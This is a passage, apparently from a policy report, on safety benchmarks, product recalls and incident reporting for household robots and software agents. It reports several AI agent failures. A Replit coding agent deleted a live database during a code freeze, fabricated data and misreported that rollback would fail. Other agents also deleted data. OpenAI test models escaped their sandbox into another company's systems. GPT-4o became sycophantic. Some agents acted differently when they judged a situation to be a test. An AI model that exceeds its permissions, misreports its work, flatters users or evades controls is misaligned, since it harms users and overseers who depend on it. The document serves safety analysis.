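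Developers could also vary how openly the instruction reveals the harm, as Chang and colleagues did. Across their twelve agents, the harm rate was 25.2% when the words alone made the danger plain, as in putting a knife on a baby, and 49.7% when only the picture showed it. A test that uses only openly malicious requests may therefore make an agent look safer than it is. For a software agent, a hidden hazard could be the instruction "send Thursday's notes to the team" when the notes contain a diagnosis.

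The other feature is the use of separate tests, one that asks the agent about a risk and one that lets it act. If an agent can explain why the notes are private but sends them anyway, more instruction about privacy may not help much, but a check before each email probably would.

### What a harm rate can support

Benchmarks are good at finding failures. Before these experiments, few developers would have guessed how often a model could call an instruction dangerous and then follow it. One such case is enough to show that the problem exists, and the team doing the hazard analysis can then add it to its list.

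The results also support some comparisons between models. With 273 episodes, chance alone could move GPT-6 Astra's 39.2% by about six percentage points either way, and by more if a model that fails one of a scene's three wordings tends to fail the others. Astra's 15-point gap from Gemini 4 Argon is probably real, but the two-point gap between Gemini and Claude Fable 5.2 could easily be due to chance.

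A comparison also has to keep the test conditions the same. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) points out that an agent's score depends on its tools, what it can observe and how many retries it gets, as well as on the model. GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 39.2% of Chang and colleagues' episodes but in only 11.2% of Zhu and colleagues' simulated ones. Zhu and colleagues gave the model more time to reason, and many of their tasks had a safe solution. Neither figure is the model's true harm rate, and a developer could quote the lower one in advertising.

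None of these rates predicts how often a robot or an agent will cause harm in ordinary use. Researchers deliberately choose dangerous scenes, but most requests in a home are harmless, so a benchmark may greatly exaggerate the everyday rate. It may also miss some hazards. Chang and colleagues left out gas leaks and burning clothes because their simulator could not show them. Jindal and colleagues dropped scenarios on which their human raters disagreed, which makes the scoring more reliable but removes some of the hardest cases.

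Grading errors matter more as models improve. People who watched 100 of Chang and colleagues' episodes agreed with the simulator's verdict on 98. That accuracy is excellent when models cause harm a quarter of the time. If a much better model caused harm once in 10,000 episodes, a grader that is wrong 2% of the time would mislabel about 200 of them, and the one real accident would be hard to find among the false alarms.

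Results also go out of date. Azeem and colleagues published their study in a journal in 2025, and that November Lindahl (2025) reported their call for independent safety certification. By then the chatbots they had tested were almost two years old. Their call may well be right, but the failure counts are for products that hardly anyone still uses.

A model may behave differently when it treats a situation as a test. Chang and colleagues had to tell their agents that the home was real, because otherwise the agents often called the baby a doll before acting on it. Also reminding the agents that the people and animals were living beings lowered the average harm rate from 37.4% to 30.4%.

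Zhu and colleagues found a related difference between simulation and their physical robot. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined tasks that involved people. With a real person at the table, neither model managed to move a cleaver safely around a hand or pass the person a small knife, and in many trials the robot did not start. The simulation did not show that the robot would be useless for these tasks, and it might equally have failed to show a danger. A software agent can find similar clues that it is in a test, such as an inbox full of invented names and an account number of 12345678.

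Testing in more realistic settings would help with several of these problems. *Agentic Robotics* (2026) finds that most of the numerical evidence it reviews comes from simulation and does not establish that a robot can work on its own for long in the physical world. For software agents, tests on a copy of a real user's accounts, made with permission and with outgoing messages blocked, would be more convincing than tests on a toy inbox.

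### The missing pass mark

Azeem and colleagues set a pass mark of zero dangerous failures across all prompts. After even one, they consider the model unsafe to put on a robot until someone has found and fixed the cause, as engineers would with an aircraft if a critical part failed on its first test flights. They add that a model with no failures might still be unsafe.

Any failure is a sensible reason for alarm, but zero failures is a poor definition of acceptable risk because the result depends on the length of the test. A model that fails on average once in 1,000 tasks has a 97% chance of passing a test with 31 tasks and almost no chance of passing one with 10,000, so a developer who wanted to pass would have a reason to test less.

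Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares its safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, none of which is a perfect barrier alone. On that view, a model with a harm rate above zero could be acceptable if other safeguards caught its mistakes. Engineers treat a robot's main controller this way, and it seems more realistic than demanding perfection from the model. But the developer then has to show how many of the mistakes the other safeguards would catch. For example, a sensor that stops the arm near people would not prevent a mistake with the pills.

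Neither team has tied a pass mark to a level of risk that users would accept, nor have Chang or Zhu and their colleagues. *ARC* (2026) makes the related criticism that ASIMOV-Agentic is necessary but insufficient, because testing a model's behaviour does not certify the whole system or establish what a robot may do at a particular site.

A benchmark score does not measure how often the dangerous situation arises. Suppose a robot puts medicine within a child's reach 61% of the time when given an instruction that would lead to it. If a family gives such an instruction once a month, the robot will do this about seven times a year. If a family gives one once in ten years, it will happen in about one home in 16 each year. The score is the same in both cases, and only records of what people ask robots to do at home could show which frequency is closer to the truth.

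## Recalls and incidents involving domestic robots

Owners of domestic robots discover failures that testing missed. If a failure is serious enough, the manufacturer has to recall the product, which can mean repairing it, replacing it, refunding the price or changing its software. Regulators publish recall notices that name the product and the hazard, so the notices are a natural source of evidence on how robots fail in the home.

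### The duty to report in the United States

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) oversees recalls of most household products in the United States. Even if nobody has been hurt, manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers must tell the CPSC about any defect that could create a substantial risk of injury, any unreasonable risk of serious injury or death, and any breach of a safety rule it enforces.

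A company has 24 hours to report to CPSC once it has the relevant information. If it is unsure whether the information must be reported, it may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. After that, CPSC presumes that the company knows whatever a diligent investigation would have found. Failing to report can bring civil or criminal penalties.

CPSC staff then evaluate the report, and in many cases decide that no corrective action is necessary. A company that wants to move quickly can use the Fast Track programme. It must stop selling the product immediately and offer customers a refund, repair or replacement. In return, CPSC staff do not make a preliminary finding that the product has a dangerous defect. The programme probably gets hazardous products out of homes sooner, but it also means that the public record of a recall may contain no official view of what was wrong.

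Most recalls offer a refund. In August 2026, CPSC's *Recalls & Product Safety Warnings* listed 1,041 refunds, 520 repairs and 336 replacements over five years. Companies offered new instructions as a remedy only eight times, which fits the three-step method's ranking of instructions last.

### The European Union's rules

The European Union's General Product Safety Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), has applied since December 2024. A manufacturer with reason to believe that its product is dangerous must immediately correct, withdraw or recall it, warn consumers and notify the authorities through an online portal. The manufacturer must also report "without undue delay" any accident that kills someone or seriously affects someone's health, though the regulation doesn't set a fixed number of hours.

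National authorities share serious cases through Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system. They have to submit a notification within four working days of a corrective measure, and the European Commission then has another four to check it before passing it to the other member states.

The General Product Safety Regulation applies in full only to products without a safety law of their own. EU-OSHA's *Regulation 2023/988/EU* lists machinery as an example of a category with its own law. If a household robot counts as machinery, machinery law sets its design requirements, but the General Product Safety Regulation still governs accident reports, Safety Gate alerts, recall notices and remedies.

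When a product is recalled in the EU, customers can normally choose between at least two of repair, replacement and refund. The recall notice must be headed "Product safety recall", and the company may not play down the danger by calling the recall "voluntary" or by pointing out that nobody has reported an accident. American notices often include both statements. The European rule probably persuades more people to unplug a dangerous product, but the American practice of publishing the number of incidents is more useful to anyone studying them.

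### Batteries and chargers

CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026) describes a typical case. In April 2026 Wybotics recalled about 5,000 pool-cleaning robots because their lithium-ion batteries could overheat. The company had received ten reports of robots overheating or catching fire, some while not charging. Nine of the reports involved property damage, and none involved an injury. Owners could exchange the robot for a different model for free. Wybotics had stopped selling the robots in 2024, so even the last buyers had owned theirs for well over a year.

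CPSC's *Aiper Elite Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* announced the recall of about 22,000 pool robots after 17 reports of overheating, one of which involved a minor burn to a fingertip. Aiper offered owners a Seagull Pro as a replacement. CPSC's *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* (2025) then announced the recall of about 32,660 Seagull Pros because an adapter could overheat, so some owners may have received a replacement that was also a fire hazard.

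Robotic mowers have similar problems. CPSC's *STIHL Incorporated Recalls Docking Stations Sold with STIHL iMOW Robotic Lawn Mowers* (2023) covers about 2,700 outdoor charging stations that could short-circuit when damp. CPSC's *Husqvarna Recalls All-Wheel Drive Robotic Lawnmowers Due to Fire Hazard* (2022) covers about 1,400 mowers, with five reports of overheating, including two fires. Husqvarna sent the mowers a software update and replaced the batteries of those that had been through more than 1,200 charging cycles. According to Martin's *Product recall*, the British regulator attributed the risk to the charging pattern, which explains why a software update could help.

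Other appliances have these problems too. CPSC's *Vacuum Cleaners* includes a July 2026 recall of about 3,660 ordinary cordless vacuum cleaners with the same battery hazard. The main difference is that a robot charges itself, so a fire is more likely to start when nobody is in the room.

### Two Segway recalls and a skateboard

The Segway is a two-wheeled, self-balancing personal transporter for a standing rider, a type that ISO's later guidance treats as a personal care robot. It stays upright by driving its wheels to keep them beneath the rider. In September 2003, CPSC (2003) announced a recall of about 6,000 Segways because a nearly empty battery might not supply enough power to do this, and the rider could fall when speeding up sharply or hitting an obstacle. Segway had received three reports of falls, including one head injury that needed stitches. The Southeast Missourian (2003) wrote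 that three people had been hurt, but the official notice specifies only the one injury.

Riders could also fall if they kept going after a low-battery alert, and some could be expected to ignore it. The new software still warned riders, but then shut the machine down. In terms of the three-step method, Segway had moved from information for the user to a safeguard.

The second recall came three years later and involved a safeguard that caused harm. When a rider went too fast, the Segway's speed limiter tilted the machine back to slow it down. CPSC's *Segway Inc. Announces Recall to Repair Segway® Personal Transporters* (2006) reports that if the rider came off during this tilt and quickly got back on, the wheels could suddenly drive in reverse and throw the rider. Segway had six reports of the problem, with head and wrist injuries, and again issued new software. The recall covered about 23,500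 machines sold since March 2002, including models from the first recall, so the two totals overlap.

This accident could happen without any part breaking, so an engineer looking for failed parts could easily have missed it. An STPA analyst would at least have asked when a reverse command to the wheels would be harmful, but would still have had to imagine someone stepping off and straight back on.

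A much more serious case followed in 2023, when Future Motion recalled about 300,000 Onewheels, which are one-wheeled self-balancing electric skateboards. The board could stop balancing when a rider pushed it beyond its limits, and the reports included four deaths. For the newer models, the remedy was a software update that makes the board buzz as it nears those limits. This fix relies more on the rider than Segway's did in 2003, because the rider has to notice the buzz and slow down.

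### Blades, feet and hedgehogs

CPSC (2008) announced a recall of about 530 LawnBott robotic mowers. The blades kept turning when someone lifted the mower, and a gap at the side was large enough for a foot to reach them. One person lifted a mower and suffered minor cuts.

American rules for walk-behind mowers require the user to hold a control on the handle, and the blade must stop when they let go. CPSC still enforces the rule, and in August 2026 it announced a recall of about 320 walk-behind mowers whose blades could run without the control. This safeguard doesn't work for a robotic mower because nobody holds it.

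Robotic mowers have had their own international appliance standard, IEC 60335-2-107, since 2012. Because it relies on sensors instead of the user's hand, it requires the blades to stop when someone lifts the mower, and it includes tests with a foot-shaped probe. Robot vacuum cleaners come under IEC 60335-2-2, which covers vacuum cleaners in general. The draft of ISO 13482 leaves mowers and cleaning robots to IEC standards of this kind.

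The mower standard was written with people in mind and may not protect animals with a different shape, such as hedgehogs. Hedgehogs are also active at night, when many owners run their mowers, and tend to stay still or curl up when they sense danger. In 2021 the Danish biologist Sophie Lund Rasmussen and colleagues published tests of 18 robotic mowers on hedgehogs that had already died. No mower detected a hedgehog without touching it, and none detected young ones weighing less than 200 grams. Some models caused severe injuries, while others consistently caused none.

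That last result matters most to a designer because it means safer mowers were already on sale. The team later observed how live hedgehogs reacted to a disarmed mower and designed a safety test using dummy hedgehogs. Some German cities, including Cologne, banned robotic mowers at night. The bans reduce hedgehogs' exposure to the mowers without changing the machines, and they work only if owners obey them.

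### Hijacked vacuum cleaners

In May 2024, hackers took control of Ecovacs Deebot X2 robot vacuums in several American cities. They shouted racist abuse through the speakers, steered the robots around, and used one to chase its owner's dog. They could also watch through the cameras. Ecovacs blamed passwords stolen from other services. Security researchers had separately found that the video feed was poorly protected because the app, rather than the company's server, checked the PIN.

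A larger exposure came to light in February 2026. Sammy Azdoufal was trying to steer his own DJI Romo vacuum with a game controller when he found that DJI's servers gave him access to about 7,000 other people's devices. He could view their camera feeds and maps of the owners' homes. DJI fixed the problem through software updates, without requiring owners to return their vacuums.

Recall law is poorly suited to privacy breaches, such as a stranger watching someone's bedroom through a robot's camera. In the US, companies' duty to report to the Consumer Product Safety Commission mainly concerns injury and death. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires assessors to consider cybersecurity, but only where an attack could affect the product's safety. Regulators have treated security flaws in a few products as safety risks. In 2019 Iceland used the European alert system to report a children's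 smartwatch, the Enox Safe-KID-One, because strangers could locate the child and talk to them through the watch. This is a useful precedent because the watch was physically harmless and the danger came from what it let other people do.

### Humanoids: a lawsuit and some videos

Humanoid robots have little history in homes, so most of what the public knows about them comes from laboratories, factories and public events. In February 2025, a Unitree H1 humanoid lurched towards spectators at a festival in China before its handlers pulled it back. In May, a video showed another H1 thrashing while it hung from a stand, as the people beside it jumped out of the way. Neither incident led to reported injuries. That September, security researchers disclosed a flaw that let anyone within Bluetooth range take control of several Unitree models, and a compromised robot could then infect others nearby.

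The most detailed allegations concern Figure, an American company that wants to put humanoid robots in homes. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company in November 2025. He alleged that Figure's robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull, that impact tests had produced about twenty times the force that causes pain, and that a malfunctioning robot had cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. He also alleged that the company weakened its safety plan after showing it to investors and dismissed him soon after he put his concerns in writing. Figure said that it dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims were false.

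These figures call for caution because a lawsuit gives only one side's account. A dented refrigerator in a company's own building is the kind of near miss that safety engineers would most like to study, but a recall database will never include it because the robot has not been sold to consumers. Outsiders hear about such incidents with prototypes when an employee sues, as in this case, or when somebody films them. American law forbids companies to punish employees who report violations of consumer product law, even if they report only to their employer, but it is unclear how much this helps someone worried about a product that is not yet on sale.

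### Eight recalls and no bad decisions

CPSC's notices include at least eight recalls of domestic robots, counting the Segways.

| Product | Units | What could go wrong | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wybotics pool robots | 5,000 | Battery overheats | Replacement |
| Aiper Elite Pro pool robots | 22,000 | Robot overheats | Replacement |
| Aiper Seagull Pro pool robots | 32,660 | Adapter overheats | Replacement |
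| Husqvarna mowers | 1,400 | Battery overheats | Software, and some new batteries |
| STIHL docking stations | 2,700 | Circuit board shorts | Repair |
| Segway (2003) | 6,000 | Control system lets the rider fall | Software |
| Segway (2006) | 23,500 | Control system throws the rider | Software |
| LawnBott mowers | 530 | Blade reaches a foot or hand | Repair |

Five of the eight cases concern energy, two concern control software and one concerns blades. None concerns the kind of wrong decision that clause 5.12 of ISO 13482 covers. The second Segway recall comes closest, because the controller reacted badly to a situation its designers had apparently not foreseen, but a Segway does not choose tasks or identify objects.

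The total depends on what counts as a robot. CPSC's *Modular Robotics Recalls Rechargeable Battery Packs Due to Burn Hazard* (2020) covers about 2,400 packs, some of them sold with classroom robot kits, and counting it would add a sixth energy recall. Counting every self-balancing vehicle would add the Onewheel and many hoverboard recalls, mostly for battery fires. Searching for the word "robot" is also unreliable, because it would miss the Segways and can pick up toys. The only robot among the 40 recalls from 29 October to 19 November 2026 in CPSC's *Recall List* is a magnetic toy whose arms and legs come off.

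The robots that people own mostly clean floors and pools or cut grass, and they mainly decide where to go next. When they get it wrong, they usually miss a corner or get stuck under a sofa. The exceptions tend to involve a person in an unexpected place. In 2015 a robot vacuum in South Korea sucked in the hair of a woman asleep on the floor, and paramedics had to free her. The benchmark robots that left medicine beside a baby were doing jobs that hardly any household robot does yet, so the record of household incidents does not show that robots make safe decisions.

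A robot's bad decisions are also harder to recognise as defects than a burnt battery, which is plainly the product's fault. If a robot brings an old man the wrong pills, his family may blame him for not checking the label, and the manufacturer may never hear about it.

### From ten reports to a failure rate

A recall notice shows that a company knew of a hazard serious enough to act on, and usually how many incidents it had heard about. The number of incidents per product sold does not measure how serious they were. Five reports from 1,400 Husqvarna mowers is 14 times the rate of six reports from 23,500 Segways, although the mowers had injured nobody and the Segways had thrown people to the ground.

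A rate per hour would be better, but calculating one requires knowing how long people used the product. Suppose that Wybotics' 5,000 customers had owned their robots for an average of two years. If every hour counts, including time in storage, the robots accumulated 87.6 million hours, and the ten reports come to about one per nine million hours, which is within the range for performance level d. If only the hours in use or on charge count, at perhaps three a week, the total is 1.56 million hours and the rate is one per 156,000, which corresponds to level b. (Performance levels grade safety functions, not whole products, so the comparison is only for scale.) The two rates differ by a factor of 56, and the notice does not include how often people used the robots.

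The number of incidents is uncertain too. Many owners whose robot overheats without causing damage will throw it away or return it for a refund instead of reporting it. The notices also divide incidents by country. For the cordless vacuums recalled in July 2026, the company had two reports from the United States and 65 from other countries, so the American figure was about 3% of the total.

Most reports to CPSC never become public. By law, CPSC may not disclose a company's report unless it has filed a complaint against the product, settled the case, published a health or safety finding or obtained the manufacturer's consent. The rule presumably makes companies more willing to report, and protects them from publicity over hazards that turn out to be minor. It also means researchers can study recalls but not the larger number of suspected defects that CPSC investigated and set aside.

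Safety Gate received 4,671 alerts in 2025, 13% more than in 2024 and the most since the system began in 2003, according to the European Commission's *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (2026). Products may have become more dangerous, or inspectors may have looked harder. The Commission's headline suggests the second explanation.

### Did a standard miss the hazard?

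None of the eight American recalls clearly shows that a robot complied with the standard and still hurt someone, which is the evidence a standards committee would find most useful.

American recall notices state when a product breaks a mandatory rule. Of the 40 recalls from 29 October to 19 November 2026, 18 cite a violation, for products such as bicycle helmets and children's pyjamas. None of the eight robot recalls cites one, but the robots may still have failed to meet voluntary standards, which the notices do not cover.

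The LawnBott recall came four years before the international standard for robotic mowers, and the Segway recalls came years before ISO 13482, so the committees had not overlooked those hazards in an existing robot standard. The mower standard requires the blades to stop when the mower is lifted, which directly addresses half of the LawnBott problem.

The causes are clearer for two pool robot recalls outside the United States. The British Office for Product Safety and Standards traced a fire risk in a Zodiac model to a plastic battery block that had too little time to cool after moulding. The block cracked when workers screwed in the battery, and water could get in. Product Safety Australia describes another robot whose power supply lacked a seal that the rules required. A better standard would not have prevented this second fault, since the manufacturer had broken the existing one. It would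 probably have done little to prevent the first, which came from poor control of production.

The Husqvarna mowers are the best candidate for a gap in the standards. Robotic mowers already had their own standard when these went on sale in 2020, and the charging pattern seems to reflect a design problem rather than a manufacturing error. But it is unclear from the public notices whether the mowers met the standard, or whether the standard's battery tests would have revealed the problem. The recall also went through Fast Track, so CPSC staff did not have to make a preliminary finding about the defect.

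The hedgehog tests are much better evidence of a gap in the safety standards, although they led to restrictions on use rather than a recall. Biologists tested the mowers without waiting for owners to report accidents, and found that a mower could pass a test designed around human feet and still badly injure a small animal.

Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, authorities can act against a product that follows the relevant European standards if evidence shows that it is dangerous. Regulators could make that evidence easier to find by stating in each recall notice which standard applied, whether the product complied with it, and whether the standard covered the hazard.

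## Reporting and correcting failures of software agents

A manufacturer recalls a defective robot vacuum cleaner because thousands of units are in people's homes. Most software agents run partly or wholly on their developer's servers, so the developer can change the product for everyone without asking customers to send anything back. This makes repair much easier, but it helps less with reporting a failure, deciding whether it is a defect, finding the people affected and telling the public.

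### Three failures

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted a live database even though Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant it should change nothing. According to the OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), it also fabricated data that covered up the error. The agent told Lemkin that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work, but Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data.

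NDTV reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, learned of the failure from Lemkin's public post and promised a refund and an investigation. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The freeze had been an instruction that the agent could ignore. Separating the databases is a design change, which takes priority over instructions in the three-step method.

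A developer could correct an agent the way OpenAI corrected its chatbot after a failure in April 2025. An update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, had made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded answers that users had marked with a thumbs up, and users sometimes prefer a model that agrees with them.

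The update did well in automated tests and a small user trial. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. It finished the release on a Friday. By Sunday, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then added sycophancy to its release tests and decided that behavioural problems could block a launch.

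The third case ended worse. *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* (Landymore, October 2026) reported that an agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality competition. The agent had access to the production server, according to *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* in Tom's Hardware. The backups also failed, so the editors have to cut the season again.

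Software agents have repeatedly deleted users' data. Days after Lemkin's case, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted another user's files, as Vanlightly recounts. In April 2026 the coding agent Cursor wiped a company's database in nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026). Replit's new safeguards protected only its own customers. A recall notice for one product can warn other manufacturers about a hazard, but a social media post is a poor substitute because it may not explain the cause and competitors have no duty to read it.

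### What developers must report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. These developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025 (Artificial intelligence models* (2025):

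- Someone gains unauthorised access to the model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk causes actual harm. The law defines such risks by the potential to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

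Penalties can reach $1 million per violation, according to the National Law Review. New York and Illinois have also enacted incident reporting requirements for frontier AI, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for high-risk systems and for the most capable general-purpose models. The table compares these duties with the American rules for consumer products.

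| Law | What triggers a report | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| US consumer product law | Among other things, a defect that could create a substantial risk of injury | 24 hours |
| SB 53 | One of the four incidents above | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days in general, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread breach |
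| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | A serious incident | Without undue delay |

The reporting duty for general-purpose models has applied since August 2025. The duty for high-risk systems will have little effect for now, because EU legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the main high-risk rules until at least December 2027. An agent that shops and answers letters would not usually fall into the high-risk category, which covers uses such as recruitment and credit scoring.

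None of the three failures above seems to meet SB 53's definition, even if the law had been in force for all of them. A much more serious incident did not meet it either. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own test. At an August hearing, a state official said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. The state's attorney general has since opened an investigation.

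Under SB 53, developers mostly have to report a failure only after it has hurt someone, whereas an American manufacturer has to report a dangerous battery before it burns anyone. The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrower duty by saying that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. A very low threshold would also cause trouble, because the state would receive a million reports a week if an agent had a million users and made one minor mistake per user per week. Developers could instead report serious failures and near misses individually, and send regular totals for the rest.

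California's AI law may soon become stricter. OpenAI has asked the state to strengthen it (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Recommendations announced in November 2026 included wider incident reporting and a state power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, also wants the state to receive enough information about serious incidents, and treats how to sort that information as one of the main choices in implementing the law.

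### When a bad decision is a defect

A bad decision by a robot or a software agent is harder to classify as a defect than a burnt battery is, because even a sound product occasionally makes mistakes.

Failure reporting and correction have a longer history in driverless cars than in software agents. In November 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of the company's vehicles. One recall concerned cars that entered closed freeway lanes, and the other, cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals. In both cases, the defect was how the software behaved in a situation that engineers could describe, rather than a broken part.

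*Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reports that Waymo knew of 11 cases in which its cars entered closed lanes. Waymo said that none had led to a collision or injury. Waymo described the recalls as voluntary. Days earlier, however, California had barred its cars from freeways and called them an "imminent hazard to public safety", according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

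This is a useful precedent for agents. A developer could define a defect as a repeated type of behaviour in a specified situation, such as deleting data after the user has forbidden changes. It would not have to show that a component had failed, or wait for a serious loss. Waymo could rely on traffic law to establish that a car should not be in a closed lane, but an agent's duties are much less clear when it answers a letter about a pension. SB 53 requires developers to publish a frontier model's intended uses and any general restrictions on them, and a regulator could compare an agent's behaviour with these.

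No American agency has NHTSA's role for software agents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) comes closest, through its power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported later that month that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. These demands are not findings of wrongdoing. They could reveal failures that no reporting law covers, but the FTC judges whether a company treated consumers unfairly or misled them, not whether its agent has a defect that needs fixing.

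### Finding the people affected

A company that sold pool robots through shops may not know who owns them, whereas Waymo can find every car because it operates its own fleet. An agent's developer is in a similar position to Waymo, because each user has an account and the server can record which version of the model handled each task.

Suppose a faulty version of an agent runs for three days and sometimes attaches the wrong file to an email. The developer can search its records for users whose agents sent attachments in that period and warn them within hours. The warning could list the files. But the people who received a stranger's medical letter, or whose address was in it, are not customers, so the developer may have to ask its users to contact them.

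Tracing is also harder when several companies supply parts of the product. Mallett's article on the deleted database wrongly names Anthropic as the operator of Cursor, a separate product that can run models from Anthropic and others. A fault in such a product could lie in the model, the software around it or the permissions the customer set. The model's developer may know only which companies buy access to it, so a warning has to pass through those companies to reach users. A useful failure report would therefore identify the agent, the model, their versions and the service on which the damage occurred.

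### Rollback as a recall

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time of the faulty update, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI replaced the model for all of them within about five days of starting the release, and users did not have to do anything. A household robot recall that depends on owners to respond, such as Wybotics' recall of its pool cleaners, could not be as fast and complete.

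Fast updates can also spread faults, though. OpenAI had delivered this one to its users in two days through the same channel. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but only if somebody had been looking for the right problem. The small trial before this release had not revealed the fault.

A fast fix may also fail. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses, and it said it had finished deploying the correction by 17 November. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the known incidents happened after the correction. The correction may still have helped, since Waymo's fleet may have grown and people may have watched the cars more closely, but the later incidents are a good reason to check. CBS News' *Waymo recalls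 thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* describes an earlier recall over that problem, and a similar hazard returned in November.

Waymo had no final fix for the closed lanes when it filed that recall, so it kept its cars off freeways. Agent developers could do the same. If an agent sometimes deletes the wrong files, its developer can immediately switch off deletion for all users, even if finding the cause takes a month. Users would have a less capable agent in the meantime.

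An update changes only what the agent does next. It cannot retrieve a sent email, and a payment may be impossible to recover. Lemkin recovered the database because an earlier version existed, while the television editors had no working backup. The remedy for a completed action therefore depends on what the developer or user arranged before the failure, such as protected copies and delays before payments become final. However, Replit's rollback also undoes later edits, database changes and the context of the user's conversation with the agent, according to The Stack. A user who rolls back too soon could therefore lose the best evidence of what went wrong.

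Models with published weights are the other major exception. The developer can release a corrected version but cannot remove the old one from other people's computers. Roetzer, a commentator quoted by Marketing AI Institute, said of the GPT-4o rollback, "If this was an open source model, you can't roll these things back." Companies that offer the model as a service could still replace it, and the makers of agents built on it could add safeguards. A warning would reach some of the other users. An open model is like a household product whose owner can ignore a recall, except that people can keep making perfect copies of the faulty version.

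### Telling the public

A developer can correct an agent without telling anyone. Users may never learn that it behaved badly for a week, so they will not know to check what it did. OpenAI published an explanation of the GPT-4o failure, but admitted that it had not announced the update that caused it in advance, because it expected the effect to be subtle.

Under SB 53, the public cannot obtain incident reports through California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymised totals, in annual reports that start in 2027. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report frankly, but people need the name of the product and the dates of the fault to find out whether their own agent is safe. American recall law also keeps most companies' reports confidential, but it produces a public notice once a recall goes ahead. A similar rule for agents would have to apply even when the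 developer had already installed the fix, because otherwise developers who fixed faults quickly would leave no public record of them.

Voluntary databases fill part of the gap. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects reports of AI incidents from the news. The text of its Replit entry, which is labelled as AI-generated, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin recovered the data. Such collections help identify types of failure but, like recall notices, are a poor basis for estimating failure rates.

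### Liability for software

Someone who suffers a loss may care more about compensation than about a corrected model. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, including software that runs on a server. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that the developer was careless. A developer can also be liable for a defect caused by a later update under its control.

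The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction or corruption of data, but excludes data used for professional purposes. Someone whose agent destroyed irreplaceable family files might have a claim for the material loss. Replit's customer and the television producers would have to rely on their contracts or on other law. Money paid to the wrong person is usually a purely financial loss, which the directive does not cover, and a breach of privacy does not qualify on its own. The directive would help with only some of the hazards in the earlier risk assessment. It also exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, which leaves out some published models.

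A court can order a developer to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume the product was defective if the developer refuses. This gives users some help against a company that holds all the records, provided the records exist.

### A flight recorder for agents

The roboticist Alan Winfield and colleagues propose in *Robot Accident Investigation* that every robot should carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight data recorder. It would store what the robot sensed, the commands sent to its motors, its position, its battery level and network connection, its speech, and the high-level decisions of its AI. Each record would have a time stamp, and new records would overwrite the oldest, as in aircraft recorders, which typically hold 17 to 25 hours.

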